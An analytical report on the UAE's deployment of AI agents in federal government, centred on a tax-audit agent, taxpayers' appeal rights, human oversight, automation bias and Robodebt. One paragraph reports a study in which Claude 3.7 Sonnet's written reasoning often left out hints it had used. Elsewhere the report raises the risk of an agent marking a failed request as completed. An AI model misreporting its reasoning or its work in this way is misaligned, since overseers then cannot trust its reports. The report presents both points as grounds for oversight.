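DLA Piper's *UAE Tax Procedures Law changes as per 1 January 2026* (2025) lists no change to these four stages.

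A review suits this case well because FTA staff who did not work on the audit look again at the same information, which already included the credit note. But Baker McKenzie explains that the taxpayer must show either a wrong calculation or a breach of procedure "during the tax audit", a period that starts when the taxpayer receives the audit notice. A review would therefore not cover an agent's mistake in selecting the company for an audit. It would also be of little use if the reviewer gave the file to the same agent, which might well miss the credit note again.

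If the company had never given the auditors the credit note, it would need a reconsideration, which allows new evidence. A dispute must go through a reconsideration before it can reach the committee. A company that starts with a reconsideration can't ask for a review later.

The committee, a member of the judiciary and two registered tax experts, is the first body outside the FTA to consider the case. The company must pay the AED 200,000 before it can file an objection there. If it files each request immediately and nobody extends a deadline, it gets the committee's decision after 70 business days, or 115 if it starts with a review. With every extension, the longer route takes 215 business days, about 43 weeks.

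The dispute can take even longer if the committee doesn't decide on time. The law lets a taxpayer go to court in that case, but according to Chambers, the Federal Supreme Court ruled in May 2025 that such an appeal was premature, treating the committee's time limits as organisational rather than strict. The company may therefore have to wait for a late decision while the FTA holds its money. Paying early can still make sense, because late-payment penalties keep growing during the dispute. At the current rate of 14 per cent a year, AED 200,000 in unpaid tax adds about AED 2,300 a month in penalties.

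Small disputes normally end with the committee, whose decision is final if the tax and penalties total AED 100,000 or less. With a 27 per cent penalty, that limit covers VAT errors on sales of up to about AED 1.57 million, so a judge may never hear a small business's appeal.

Taxpayers may have two other routes. The Federal Supreme Court has allowed them to dispute the debt itself when the FTA asks a judge to enforce it. A taxpayer may also file a voluntary disclosure up to five years after the tax period if an assessment is too high. It is unclear whether the FTA would accept one from a company that had simply missed the deadline to object.

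In court, the company normally has to prove its claim, and neither side has to hand over documents that hurt its own case. But in Appeal No. 212 of 2023, the Federal Supreme Court accepted that the burden of proof may shift to the FTA if only the FTA holds the documents needed to check a claim. If the FTA doesn't produce them, the court may draw a conclusion in the taxpayer's favour. The log of an agent's steps could be such a document. The trading company could win without the log because it has its own copy of the credit note. A company would need the log more if the agent had relied on a supplier's records or a comparison with competitors.

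### What the taxpayer learns about the AI

The FTA probably has to tell the company that it used AI, but not how the agent reached its finding. According to Al Bayan, the decree-law requires disclosure when an AI system has a substantial role in preparing a decision or procedure with legal effects for a particular person. The duty is subject to confidentiality, security and information protection. An assessment has legal effects, and the agent's role in preparing it seems substantial because it produced the finding behind it, though the FTA could argue that the auditor made the decision.

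The published provisions do not include a right to the agent's reasoning, and the FTA may still withhold its internal correspondence and decisions.

A sentence such as "AI systems helped to prepare this decision" might satisfy the duty but be nearly useless, especially if it appeared on every letter. A more useful notice would list the agent's findings and the documents behind each one. The company would see the two invoices and know at once which document was missing.

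The duty may not apply at all, because the decree-law exempts AI that only generates content, analyses information or makes suggestions, and cannot independently decide how to proceed or act through other tools. The law probably applies if the agent chooses which ledgers and bank statements to open and follows up what it finds, but probably not if an auditor uploads the files and a language model summarises them. A misread invoice could lead to the same tax bill in both cases. The official description of the tax auditing agent is consistent with either.

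### What federal bodies may automate

The decree-law gives federal bodies general permission to use AI in their work and decisions, so the government doesn't have to amend each law separately. Using AI does not transfer or delegate a body's powers. *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities* (Al Amir, 2026) also reported that AI systems may support analysis and draft recommendations but may not exercise discretionary powers.

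In tax, this should prevent an agent from deciding whom to audit, because the regulation leaves that decision to the FTA's "sole discretion". Adding up the VAT on an agreed list of sales involves no discretion. The hard cases are in between, such as whether a director's trip was for business. That is a question of fact with one right answer in principle, but competent auditors could disagree about it.

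Human review is compulsory, but a person doesn't have to approve every decision. Al Bayan reports that the form of oversight can vary with the use, its risks and the system's autonomy, unless another law expressly bans automation. A federal body could perhaps let an agent restart servers and review a sample of the restarts the next day. A tax assessment of AED 200,000 should require a person's approval beforehand.

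Much of this depends on rules that the Cabinet has yet to issue. TAG 91.1's *UAE issues law regulating use of AI in federal entities* lists general rules for all federal bodies and possible special rules for particular bodies, sectors or activities. Each body must also assess and classify the risks before and during use. In June, experts interviewed for Computer Weekly's *UAE’s push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability* (2026) called for working controls instead of policy documents. The Cabinet could provide such controls, for example by specifying which decisions need advance approval and how long bodies must keep an agent's logs.

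The Agentic AI Project's own guidance gives taxpayers little help. The right to object in its August guide applies to services that customers request, and an audit is not one of them. Officials have not announced a similar guide for audits and inspections.

### The exemption in the data protection law

The UAE's general data protection law doesn't bind the FTA, so taxpayers can't rely on its right to object to automated decisions that have legal consequences or seriously affect them. Article 2 of the *Federal Decree by Law Concerning the Protection of Personal Data* (UAE Legislation, 2021) exempts government data and government bodies that control or process personal data. This also frees federal bodies from the law's duties to keep personal data accurate and correct errors.

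The trading company would gain little even without the exemption, because the law covers only data about individuals. Its sales ledger is not personal data, although the names of employees and customers in it are.

Other laws protect confidentiality. The Tax Procedures Law forbids any person who obtains information under it from disclosing that information or using it for another purpose. A "person" can be a company, so a technology supplier that trained its own models on taxpayers' records would presumably break the rule. The new decree-law adds that AI systems may receive data only for the authorised purpose and with safeguards against unauthorised access. These rules should help keep a company's accounts secret, but they don't help the company correct an agent's conclusions about those accounts.

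### When a human leads

The core principle of the project's strategy work is "human leads, AI enables", according to webindia123's *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (2026). In April, Middle East AI News' *UAE to deploy agentic AI across 50% of government* described systems acting "without human intervention". For decisions that involve discretion, the decree-law is much closer to the principle than to that description.

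The principle is hard to apply to the misread invoice because the auditor made the formal decision using evidence the agent had chosen. The auditor's approval was a real check only if the auditor could reasonably have withheld it.

That takes time, and an auditor who has seven working hours to approve 60 assessments can spend only seven minutes on each, which isn't enough to go through a year of invoices. The auditor also needs to see evidence against the finding. Both invoices were genuine, so opening them only made the auditor more confident in the mistake. A list of credit notes from the same months, or of files the agent had not opened, would have given the auditor a reason to doubt it.

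Auditors must also be free to refuse, and refusing shouldn't be much more work than approving. If approving takes one click and refusing means writing an explanation to a manager with a speed target, most auditors will approve. The government has said it will judge senior officials partly by how fast they adopt agentic AI, so some managers will have such targets.

Experiments show that people easily accept wrong advice from a machine. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 82 per cent with correct suggestions to about 45 per cent with wrong ones.

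Training may not be enough either. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. That group scored 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the others. The federal plan to train 80,000 employees may therefore reduce this problem without solving it.

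Better agents could make supervision worse. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, then at Harvard, gave 181 recruiters AI advice of varying quality on job applications. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse AI. An auditor who has seen an agent get 200 files right will probably, and understandably, read the next one less carefully, and so be more likely to miss a mistake.

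The evidence is mixed. In three Dutch experiments published by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc in 2023, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, participants did not follow an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants may have been unusually wary because they took part soon after a national scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits, but the two earlier experiments gave the same result. People may defer to advice whoever gives it. An auditor might have accepted the same mistake from a junior colleague, although a junior colleague would not have written thousands of reports a month.

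None of these experiments involved tax auditors, but they suggest that blaming the auditor alone would be unfair and would not stop the agent from missing credit notes. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The decree-law keeps responsibility with the federal body, but its published provisions do not divide that responsibility among the auditor, the team that set up the agent and the supplier. The FTA could do this itself by naming a senior official who answers for the agent's error rate and can switch the agent off.

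### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme automated welfare debts and left recipients to disprove them. The government compared the income that recipients had reported each fortnight with annual figures from the tax office. If the two didn't seem to match and the recipient didn't supply other evidence, the system divided the annual income evenly over the fortnights.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight in the first half of the year, A$26,000 in total, then lost her job and earned nothing in the second half. She claimed benefits only in the second half and correctly reported no income. But the system averaged her earnings over all 26 fortnights, so she appeared to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits.

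Under a simplified benefit that pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, an income of A$1,000 a fortnight would entitle her to only A$50. The system would therefore calculate an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights and bill her A$5,850, although she owed nothing. Averaging works only for people with a steady income, and many people on benefits move in and out of work.

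Before Robodebt, government employees often asked employers for pay records when the figures didn't match. The scheme left this to welfare recipients, some of whom had to find payslips from years earlier. UAE tax law also makes taxpayers prove that their returns are right, but a company that must keep accounts can do so more easily than a welfare recipient could.

The Australian government wrongly claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019 and later repaid the money. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

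In July 2023, a royal commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law. Members of the appeals tribunal later rejected averaged debts repeatedly. The department neither appealed nor changed its method, and other recipients could not use the tribunal's decisions because they were not published. The commission recommended that government bodies explain in plain language where they automate decisions, and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. The UAE's duty to disclose AI covers part of the first recommendation, but its published provisions contain nothing like the second.

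Robodebt used a fixed formula, not a language model, so it made the same mistake every time, and people could show the flaw with simple arithmetic. An agent might miss a credit note in one company's file and notice one in the next. Each mistake would then look isolated, and the affected companies would have more trouble proving a pattern.

An agent could also have done better than the formula by asking the woman for her payslips, seeing that they stopped in December and closing the case. But if officials had instructed it to average her income, it would probably have done so and written her a clear, polite explanation that was wrong. The main fault was that officials kept using the method after lawyers and tribunal members had told them it was unlawful, and a better model would not have changed that.

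### What agents could do better than officials

Human officials are not a very reliable alternative. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe a test in which an insurance company's underwriters set prices for the same cases. Two underwriters typically differed by 55 per cent, while managers had expected about 10 per cent. Tax auditors may differ less, since the law gives them more exact rules, but a company's bill probably still depends somewhat on who audits it. If every audit used the same agent with the same instructions, that variation should shrink. The results would be fairer only if the agent was also accurate, because a system can be consistently wrong, as Robodebt was.

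Agents can also leave much fuller records than human auditors. A log can list every document an agent opened and when, whereas an auditor's file rarely shows which invoices the auditor only skimmed. In the trading company's case, a reviewer would see from the log within minutes that the agent had never opened the credit note.

A reviewer should trust the log of what the agent did over the agent's own explanation of why it did it. In 2025 Anthropic put hints about the answers into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may be more open about their reasoning, but a reviewer should still give the log more weight.

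The logs would help most after the first company wins. The FTA could search them for every other audit in which the agent missed a credit note, and correct all those assessments together. With human auditors, it would have to reopen the files by hand. However, the Tax Procedures Law requires the FTA to amend an assessment when new information surfaces only if the assessment was an estimate. Other companies that accepted the same mistake and paid would therefore depend on the FTA to correct it voluntarily, unless the Cabinet's new rules require it to.

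## How media and analysts received the launch

Most reports of the launch repeated the official text, and some made the agents sound more independent than officials had. Journalists can find repeated mistakes that no single taxpayer would notice, as The Markup did with New York's MyCity chatbot, but no similar reporting has appeared about the UAE's four agents.

### Who owns the newspapers

Sheikh Mansour, who supervises the Agentic AI Project, also controls the company that owns The National, a leading English-language newspaper. State Media Monitor's *International Media Investments (IMI)*, a profile in a database of government influence over the media, traces the paper's ownership to IMI and its parent, ADMIC, which is Sheikh Mansour's investment company. Arabian Business' *Abu Dhabi Media Company sells the National newspaper* reported the same ownership when IMI bought the paper from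 a state company in 2016. The British trade publication Press Gazette also names him as IMI's owner.

The database's 2026 profiles *Emirates News Agency (WAM)*, *Abu Dhabi Media Network (ADMN)* and *Dubai Media Incorporated (DMI)* cover most of the other outlets that reported on the project.

| Outlet | Owner | Connection with government |
|---|---|---|
| WAM | National Media Authority | A federal body under the Cabinet |
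| The National | IMI | Sheikh Mansour controls its parent company |
| Aletihad | Abu Dhabi Media Network | Belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi |
| Al Bayan, Emarat Al Youm, Emirates 24/7 | Dubai Media Incorporated | Belongs to the government of Dubai, whose ruler is the federal prime minister |
| Gulf News | Al Nisr Publishing, part of the Al Tayer Group | The group's chairman is a former minister |

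Khaleej Times comes from Galadari Printing and Publishing, according to Khaleej Times' *About Us*.

These links don't make the reports false, and WAM is the best source for what the Cabinet announced. But The National's owner is in charge of the project that the newspaper praises. State Media Monitor found no documented government orders to IMI's editors, but also no charter protecting their independence. It judged that The National avoids sensitive subjects such as the country's leaders and domestic governance.

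A privately owned newspaper would face pressure too. Reporters Without Borders ranked the UAE 158th of 180 countries for press freedom in 2026, six places higher than the year before, according to State Media Monitor's country overview. Journalists and bloggers who criticise the authorities risk surveillance and prosecution. In May, the month of the launch, the Committee to Protect Journalists reported in *Press crackdowns in Gulf spike following Iran war, risk becoming permanent* (2026) that Gulf states including the UAE had detained journalists for routine work such as filming events in public. Asking about a tax agent's error rate is probably much safer than filming the effects of a war, but a reporter can't be sure where the limit is.

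### How the wording changed

Gulf Today's *Technology must serve people and enhance quality of life* (2026) reproduced official passages almost unchanged. Fast Company Middle East's *UAE launches AI agents across government to automate public services* reworded the announcement without adding outside comment. Gulf News' *Sheikh Mohammed reviews UAE Agentic AI transformation plans at government retreat* called the agents "AI assistants", a term that fits the official descriptions well.

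The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) repeated the four descriptions accurately, but defined AI agents as systems that make decisions "with limited supervision", a phrase that isn't in the launch text. Later in May, another article in The National described officials as unleashing agents "to manage tax auditing, technical support and procurement", although officials had used "manage" only for IT services.

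MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Rolls Out 4 AI Agents to Speed Procurement, Audits, and Support* overstated the agents' role, reporting that "these AI agents are set to convert 50%" of government services and operations. The official text links the launch to that target but doesn't present the four agents as enough to reach it. One of the four only helps service employees look up information.

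The official text changed most when Middle East AI News rewrote it and MENA Startup Digest's *UAE Deploys First AI Agents to Automate Key Government Services* then used that version as its source.

| Subject | Official text | Middle East AI News | MENA Startup Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of people | Three of the four agents help staff | "autonomous AI execution" | "without direct human intervention" |
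| Status of the agents | Launched | "live operational deployment" | "now operational" |
| ADNOC's 80 per cent | Use reached 80 per cent over 90 days | 80 per cent "across the organisation" | The same, as proof of "a successful model" |

MENA Startup Digest's claim about human intervention doesn't fit the rest of its article, in which the customer happiness agent gives information to employees. The phrase may come from April, when officials used similar words to describe the whole programme. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI to take over half of UAE public sector* repeated those words, also about the whole programme. Using them to describe the four agents could lead readers to think that software now audits companies on its own.

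None of these launch reports gave an error rate, a start date or the name of the body using each agent. Middle East AI News wrote that the agents' impact could be "tracked directly against performance outcomes", but reported no outcomes.

### Consultants and suppliers

The experts quoted in the UAE press mostly gave sensible reasons for optimism, but many of them sell something the project needs. Four days after the launch, Ibrahim (2026) interviewed five of them for the Aletihad article *UAE's agentic AI push could turn government into engine of economic speed*.

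Lisa Lyons of the consultancy Mercer argued that the UAE can align policy, staff and services faster than many larger governments. Jad Haddad of Oliver Wyman, Mercer's sister company, expected the largest gains in services that involve many documents, clear rules and several government bodies. He added that faster, more predictable permits would reduce costs for businesses. Both firms advise clients on this kind of change. Hetarth Patel, whose company WebEngage sells customer-engagement software, pointed to years of investment in digital government.

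Abhay Pandey, who runs two consulting companies, thought investors would like the UAE's willingness to act while other countries were still debating "frameworks, policies and risk boundaries". He also expected more demand for compliance tools and AI governance specialists. Those debates are partly about who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake, so skipping them is an advantage only if the answers turn out not to matter. Vasudha Khandeparkar, an AI and data specialist, focused more on the agents' limits, saying that they need human oversight and that the employees who already do the work are best placed to catch unusual cases.

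The National quoted executives from two companies with a more direct interest. Amr Kamel, chief executive of Microsoft UAE, described permit applications that identify missing documents before a person submits them. Thomas Pramotedham, chief executive of the Abu Dhabi company Presight, argued that agents were already working in critical systems. Both companies joined FedAI in November. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) puts Microsoft first among the foreign partners.

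Presight also told The National that it processes two million decisions a day within the UAE government, or roughly one for every five residents. Most of these "decisions" must therefore be very small, such as classifying a document, and the number doesn't show how many were correct.

In August, two Deloitte Middle East partners discussed Abu Dhabi's government with the reporter Ali Al Hammadi. Mike Horseman recommended giving each agent only the independence its task requires, and making every action explainable and auditable. *How Agentic AI could reshape government services in Abu Dhabi* (Al Hammadi, 2026) quotes Shargil Ahmad as saying that "we are uniquely well-positioned" to become the first AI-native government. Ahmad's "we" suggests a commercial interest, because Deloitte was also presenting products built on the design of the platform that supports that government. Horseman's advice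 is still good, and following it would probably slow sales of the most autonomous agents.

The World Economic Forum praised a different system, the UAE's federal human resources assistant. Al Jundi's *World Economic Forum Highlights UAE Model for Agentic AI in Government Transformation* reported that a Forum paper drew extensively on the UAE's experience and presented the assistant as a leading model. The assistant answers employees' questions, so even strong results from it would be little evidence of how well AI agents handle tax audits.

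### Luukas Ilves and The Agentic State

Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of Estonia, was the only foreign speaker named in the Dubai Media Office's account of the retreat. He co-founded The Agentic State, an initiative that encourages governments to adopt AI agents. The account summarises his session on redesigning government work but doesn't quote him.

Ilves's opinion of the UAE is known only from a paraphrase in Pillai's *UAE Unveils First Government AI Agents to Automate Public Services*, which reported that he saw the country becoming a leading example of proactive AI governance instead of reactive policymaking. He may have been praising its planning, its laws or simply its speed. He was a guest of the government and promotes the technology, so some praise was to be expected.

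His initiative's publications give a better idea of what he thinks governments need. *The Agentic State*, a white paper by Ilves, Kilian and colleagues (2025), covers ten layers of government. It is intended as "a starting point, not a finished product", giving governments a shared basis for experiments. Ilves and Manuel Kilian, who runs a government technology centre in Berlin, presented a longer Vision Paper in Tallinn later that year. ComplexDiscovery's *The Agentic State* reports their view that agents are the largest disruption to government since modern bureaucracy began and should act within defined boundaries.

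The Vision Paper goes much further than the UAE's official descriptions. It describes fully automated procurement, in which agents find suppliers, compare offers and adapt contracts as needs change, according to a reader's summary (yamenajjour, *Vision Paper*). Companies' own agents would also report to regulators in real time, so authorities would no longer discover violations years later. UAE law still leaves contract awards to employees, but e-invoicing is a step towards real-time reporting.

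The paper also lists six foundations that governments need first, including governance of the agents, which covers accountability, safety, and ways for people to appeal and get redress. The Agentic State's website also promises "more accountable institutions" and faster decisions. The UAE has made some progress on governance with its new decree-law and its guide for public services, but it has not announced a right for taxpayers to see why an agent flagged an invoice.

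### Reasons to expect success

Axios' *UAE's big bet on AI* (2026) says a democracy couldn't copy the UAE's approach because the country's ruling family controls both government and business, so its leaders can order changes that other governments would have to negotiate. The article is about Abu Dhabi's TAMM app, but the federal Cabinet used the same kind of power in November when it instructed all federal entities to connect to Mira. An order can't make those entities' records accurate or their rules clear enough for an agent to follow.

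The country also has good digital services to build on, such as UAE Pass and TAMM, which Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of the finance company Reem Finance, pointed to in April in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*. Residents are also used to AI. At the retreat, Al Gergawi cited a Microsoft report that put AI adoption in the UAE above 70 per cent, the highest rate in the world. Microsoft has an obvious interest in AI adoption, and using a chatbot is different from trusting an agent with a passport application, but the public is unlikely to reject Mira only because it is unfamiliar.

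The federal government should copy at least one feature of TAMM. A resident can photograph a broken streetlight, and AI sends the report to the right department. Mohamed Al Askar, who runs the app, told Axios that the department can't close the request until the resident confirms the repair. If Mira worked the same way, an agent could not mark a failed request as completed.

Money is less of a problem for the UAE than for most countries. Ibrahim reported that it had committed more than US$100 billion to data centres, cloud platforms and other digital infrastructure, although this is a national figure and most of it won't pay for redesigning federal services. The two experts in Computer Weekly disagreed about whether the UAE had enough computing power. Manish Ranjan of the market research company IDC thought the capacity was largely in place, while Roushdy worried about a shortage of domestic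 computing power for sensitive work. Axios, citing The Wall Street Journal, later reported in July that the United States was expanding the UAE's access to advanced chips, which helps with Roushdy's concern.

The small federal workforce should help too, because the UAE has 80,000 people to train, while Britain has more than 500,000 civil servants. But a small country needs nearly as many kinds of procedure as a large one, since it still has to issue passports, license doctors and tax companies. The UAE therefore has fewer employees to redesign each procedure and fewer past cases on which to test an agent.

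### Reasons for doubt

Even supporters noticed the short deadline. The National's editorial *The UAE is on a journey to see what Agentic AI can do* (2026), published hours before the launch, called the two-year timetable "ambitious" and welcomed the chance to learn what doesn't work. Ranjan described redesigning workflows and policies as the hardest part and said it takes several years in a federal government. He also wanted continuous audits for bias, because the UAE's population has so many languages and cultures. The 90-day sprints seem to have produced more plans than working agents, which fits his warning about how long the redesign takes.

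Aben Pagar of Konexo found Gulf governments' AI rules stronger on paper than in practice, and told Computer Weekly in June that every system needs a named owner responsible for its performance and risks. Konexo belongs to the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, which also employs the article's other expert, an AI specialist, and the group sells advice on such matters. Still, officials could adopt the proposal for the four agents at very little cost by publishing the name of each agent's owner.

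The most detailed advice came from a closed-door meeting held by ORF Middle East, the Gulf branch of an Indian think tank. Its *Roundtable Roundup* recommends starting with frequent, low-risk services such as parking and licence renewals. It calls for strong human oversight and accessible appeals in taxation, and for independent certification and clear liability before agents of any kind are used on a large scale. The federal government included tax auditing among its first four agents. That is compatible with the advice if the agent only prepares material for an auditor, but much harder to defend if it does more. The decree-law has since addressed part of the liability question, but officials have announced no independent certification.

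The participants, whom the think tank doesn't name, also warned that keeping data in the country does not guarantee that services will keep running, citing cloud disruptions and regional tensions. The war with Iran makes this a practical concern for a government that plans to run at least 90 per cent of its agentic systems on secure government infrastructure.

The clearest criticism came from the German technology site The Decoder after the April announcement. *The UAE wants half its government run by autonomous AI agents within two years* warned that such systems make errors and can amplify bias, and that the UAE, which lacks democratic checks and restricts its press, offers little oversight of them. The article appeared before the four agents launched and doesn't identify a particular failure in the UAE. Its point about oversight is stronger than its point about errors, since human officials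 make errors too. In Australia, a royal commission eventually made the Robodebt scheme's failures public. An equally serious problem in the UAE could stay hidden from the public for longer, and the central authority that speeds up the project would also make the problem easier to conceal.

*UAE Plans Massive Government Automation with Agentic AI* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, labelled the April plan a "hazard", meaning that it could plausibly lead to harm but hadn't done so. AI generated the entry's explanation from news articles, and the page states that it doesn't represent the OECD's views. One of those articles was headlined "Dubai Will be Run By AI Agents", although the plan concerns the federal government.

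Rights groups describe the conditions for criticism in the UAE rather than the agents. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; United Arab Emirates* (2026), which covers 2025, before the project existed, reports severe restrictions on free expression and efforts to prevent scrutiny of human rights violations. Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* scores the country 18 out of 100 for freedom. Favourable coverage has come from abroad as well. In August, *Human-centric AI* (2026), in the Indian magazine The Week, emphasised human control and accountability.

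A few English-language web and news searches, including one for criticism, found no independent test of the four agents and no assessment of them by a rights group. The searches did not cover Arabic sources or the rights groups' own websites, so they may have missed some criticism. Officials could answer many of the doubts by publishing results for the four agents, but more than six months after the launch they had not released any.

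### Predictions so far

In May, Mark Daley, who has no apparent stake in the project, thought a single government concierge was possible within a decade or sooner. Six months later, Al Gergawi presented Mira and gave March as its starting date (Al Nowais, 2026, *UAE unveils government AI assistant called Mira to boost public services*).

A launch in March would fall well within the decade Daley gave, but the concierge he described would handle all government services, including driving licences. Dubai's own transport authority issues licences in the emirate, so Mira could cover every federal service and still not handle a Dubai resident's driving licence.

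Xavier Fresquet, who heads an AI centre at Sorbonne University Abu Dhabi, made a similar prediction in the same article. He expected agents to understand a person's circumstances, such as a change of job, and coordinate the response across departments. His university is a partnership with Abu Dhabi's government, so he is less of an outsider than Daley. Mira's planned services fit his prediction, but the hard part is coordinating departments, and nobody can judge that until real users need it.

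Roushdy's April prediction has held up best so far. He thought the 50 per cent target was achievable if it counted services that AI only assists, especially simple and frequent ones. He expected questions of trust and accountability to keep limiting fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. In November the Cabinet approved a target for models "supported by" agentic AI, and in December the government announced compulsory human review.
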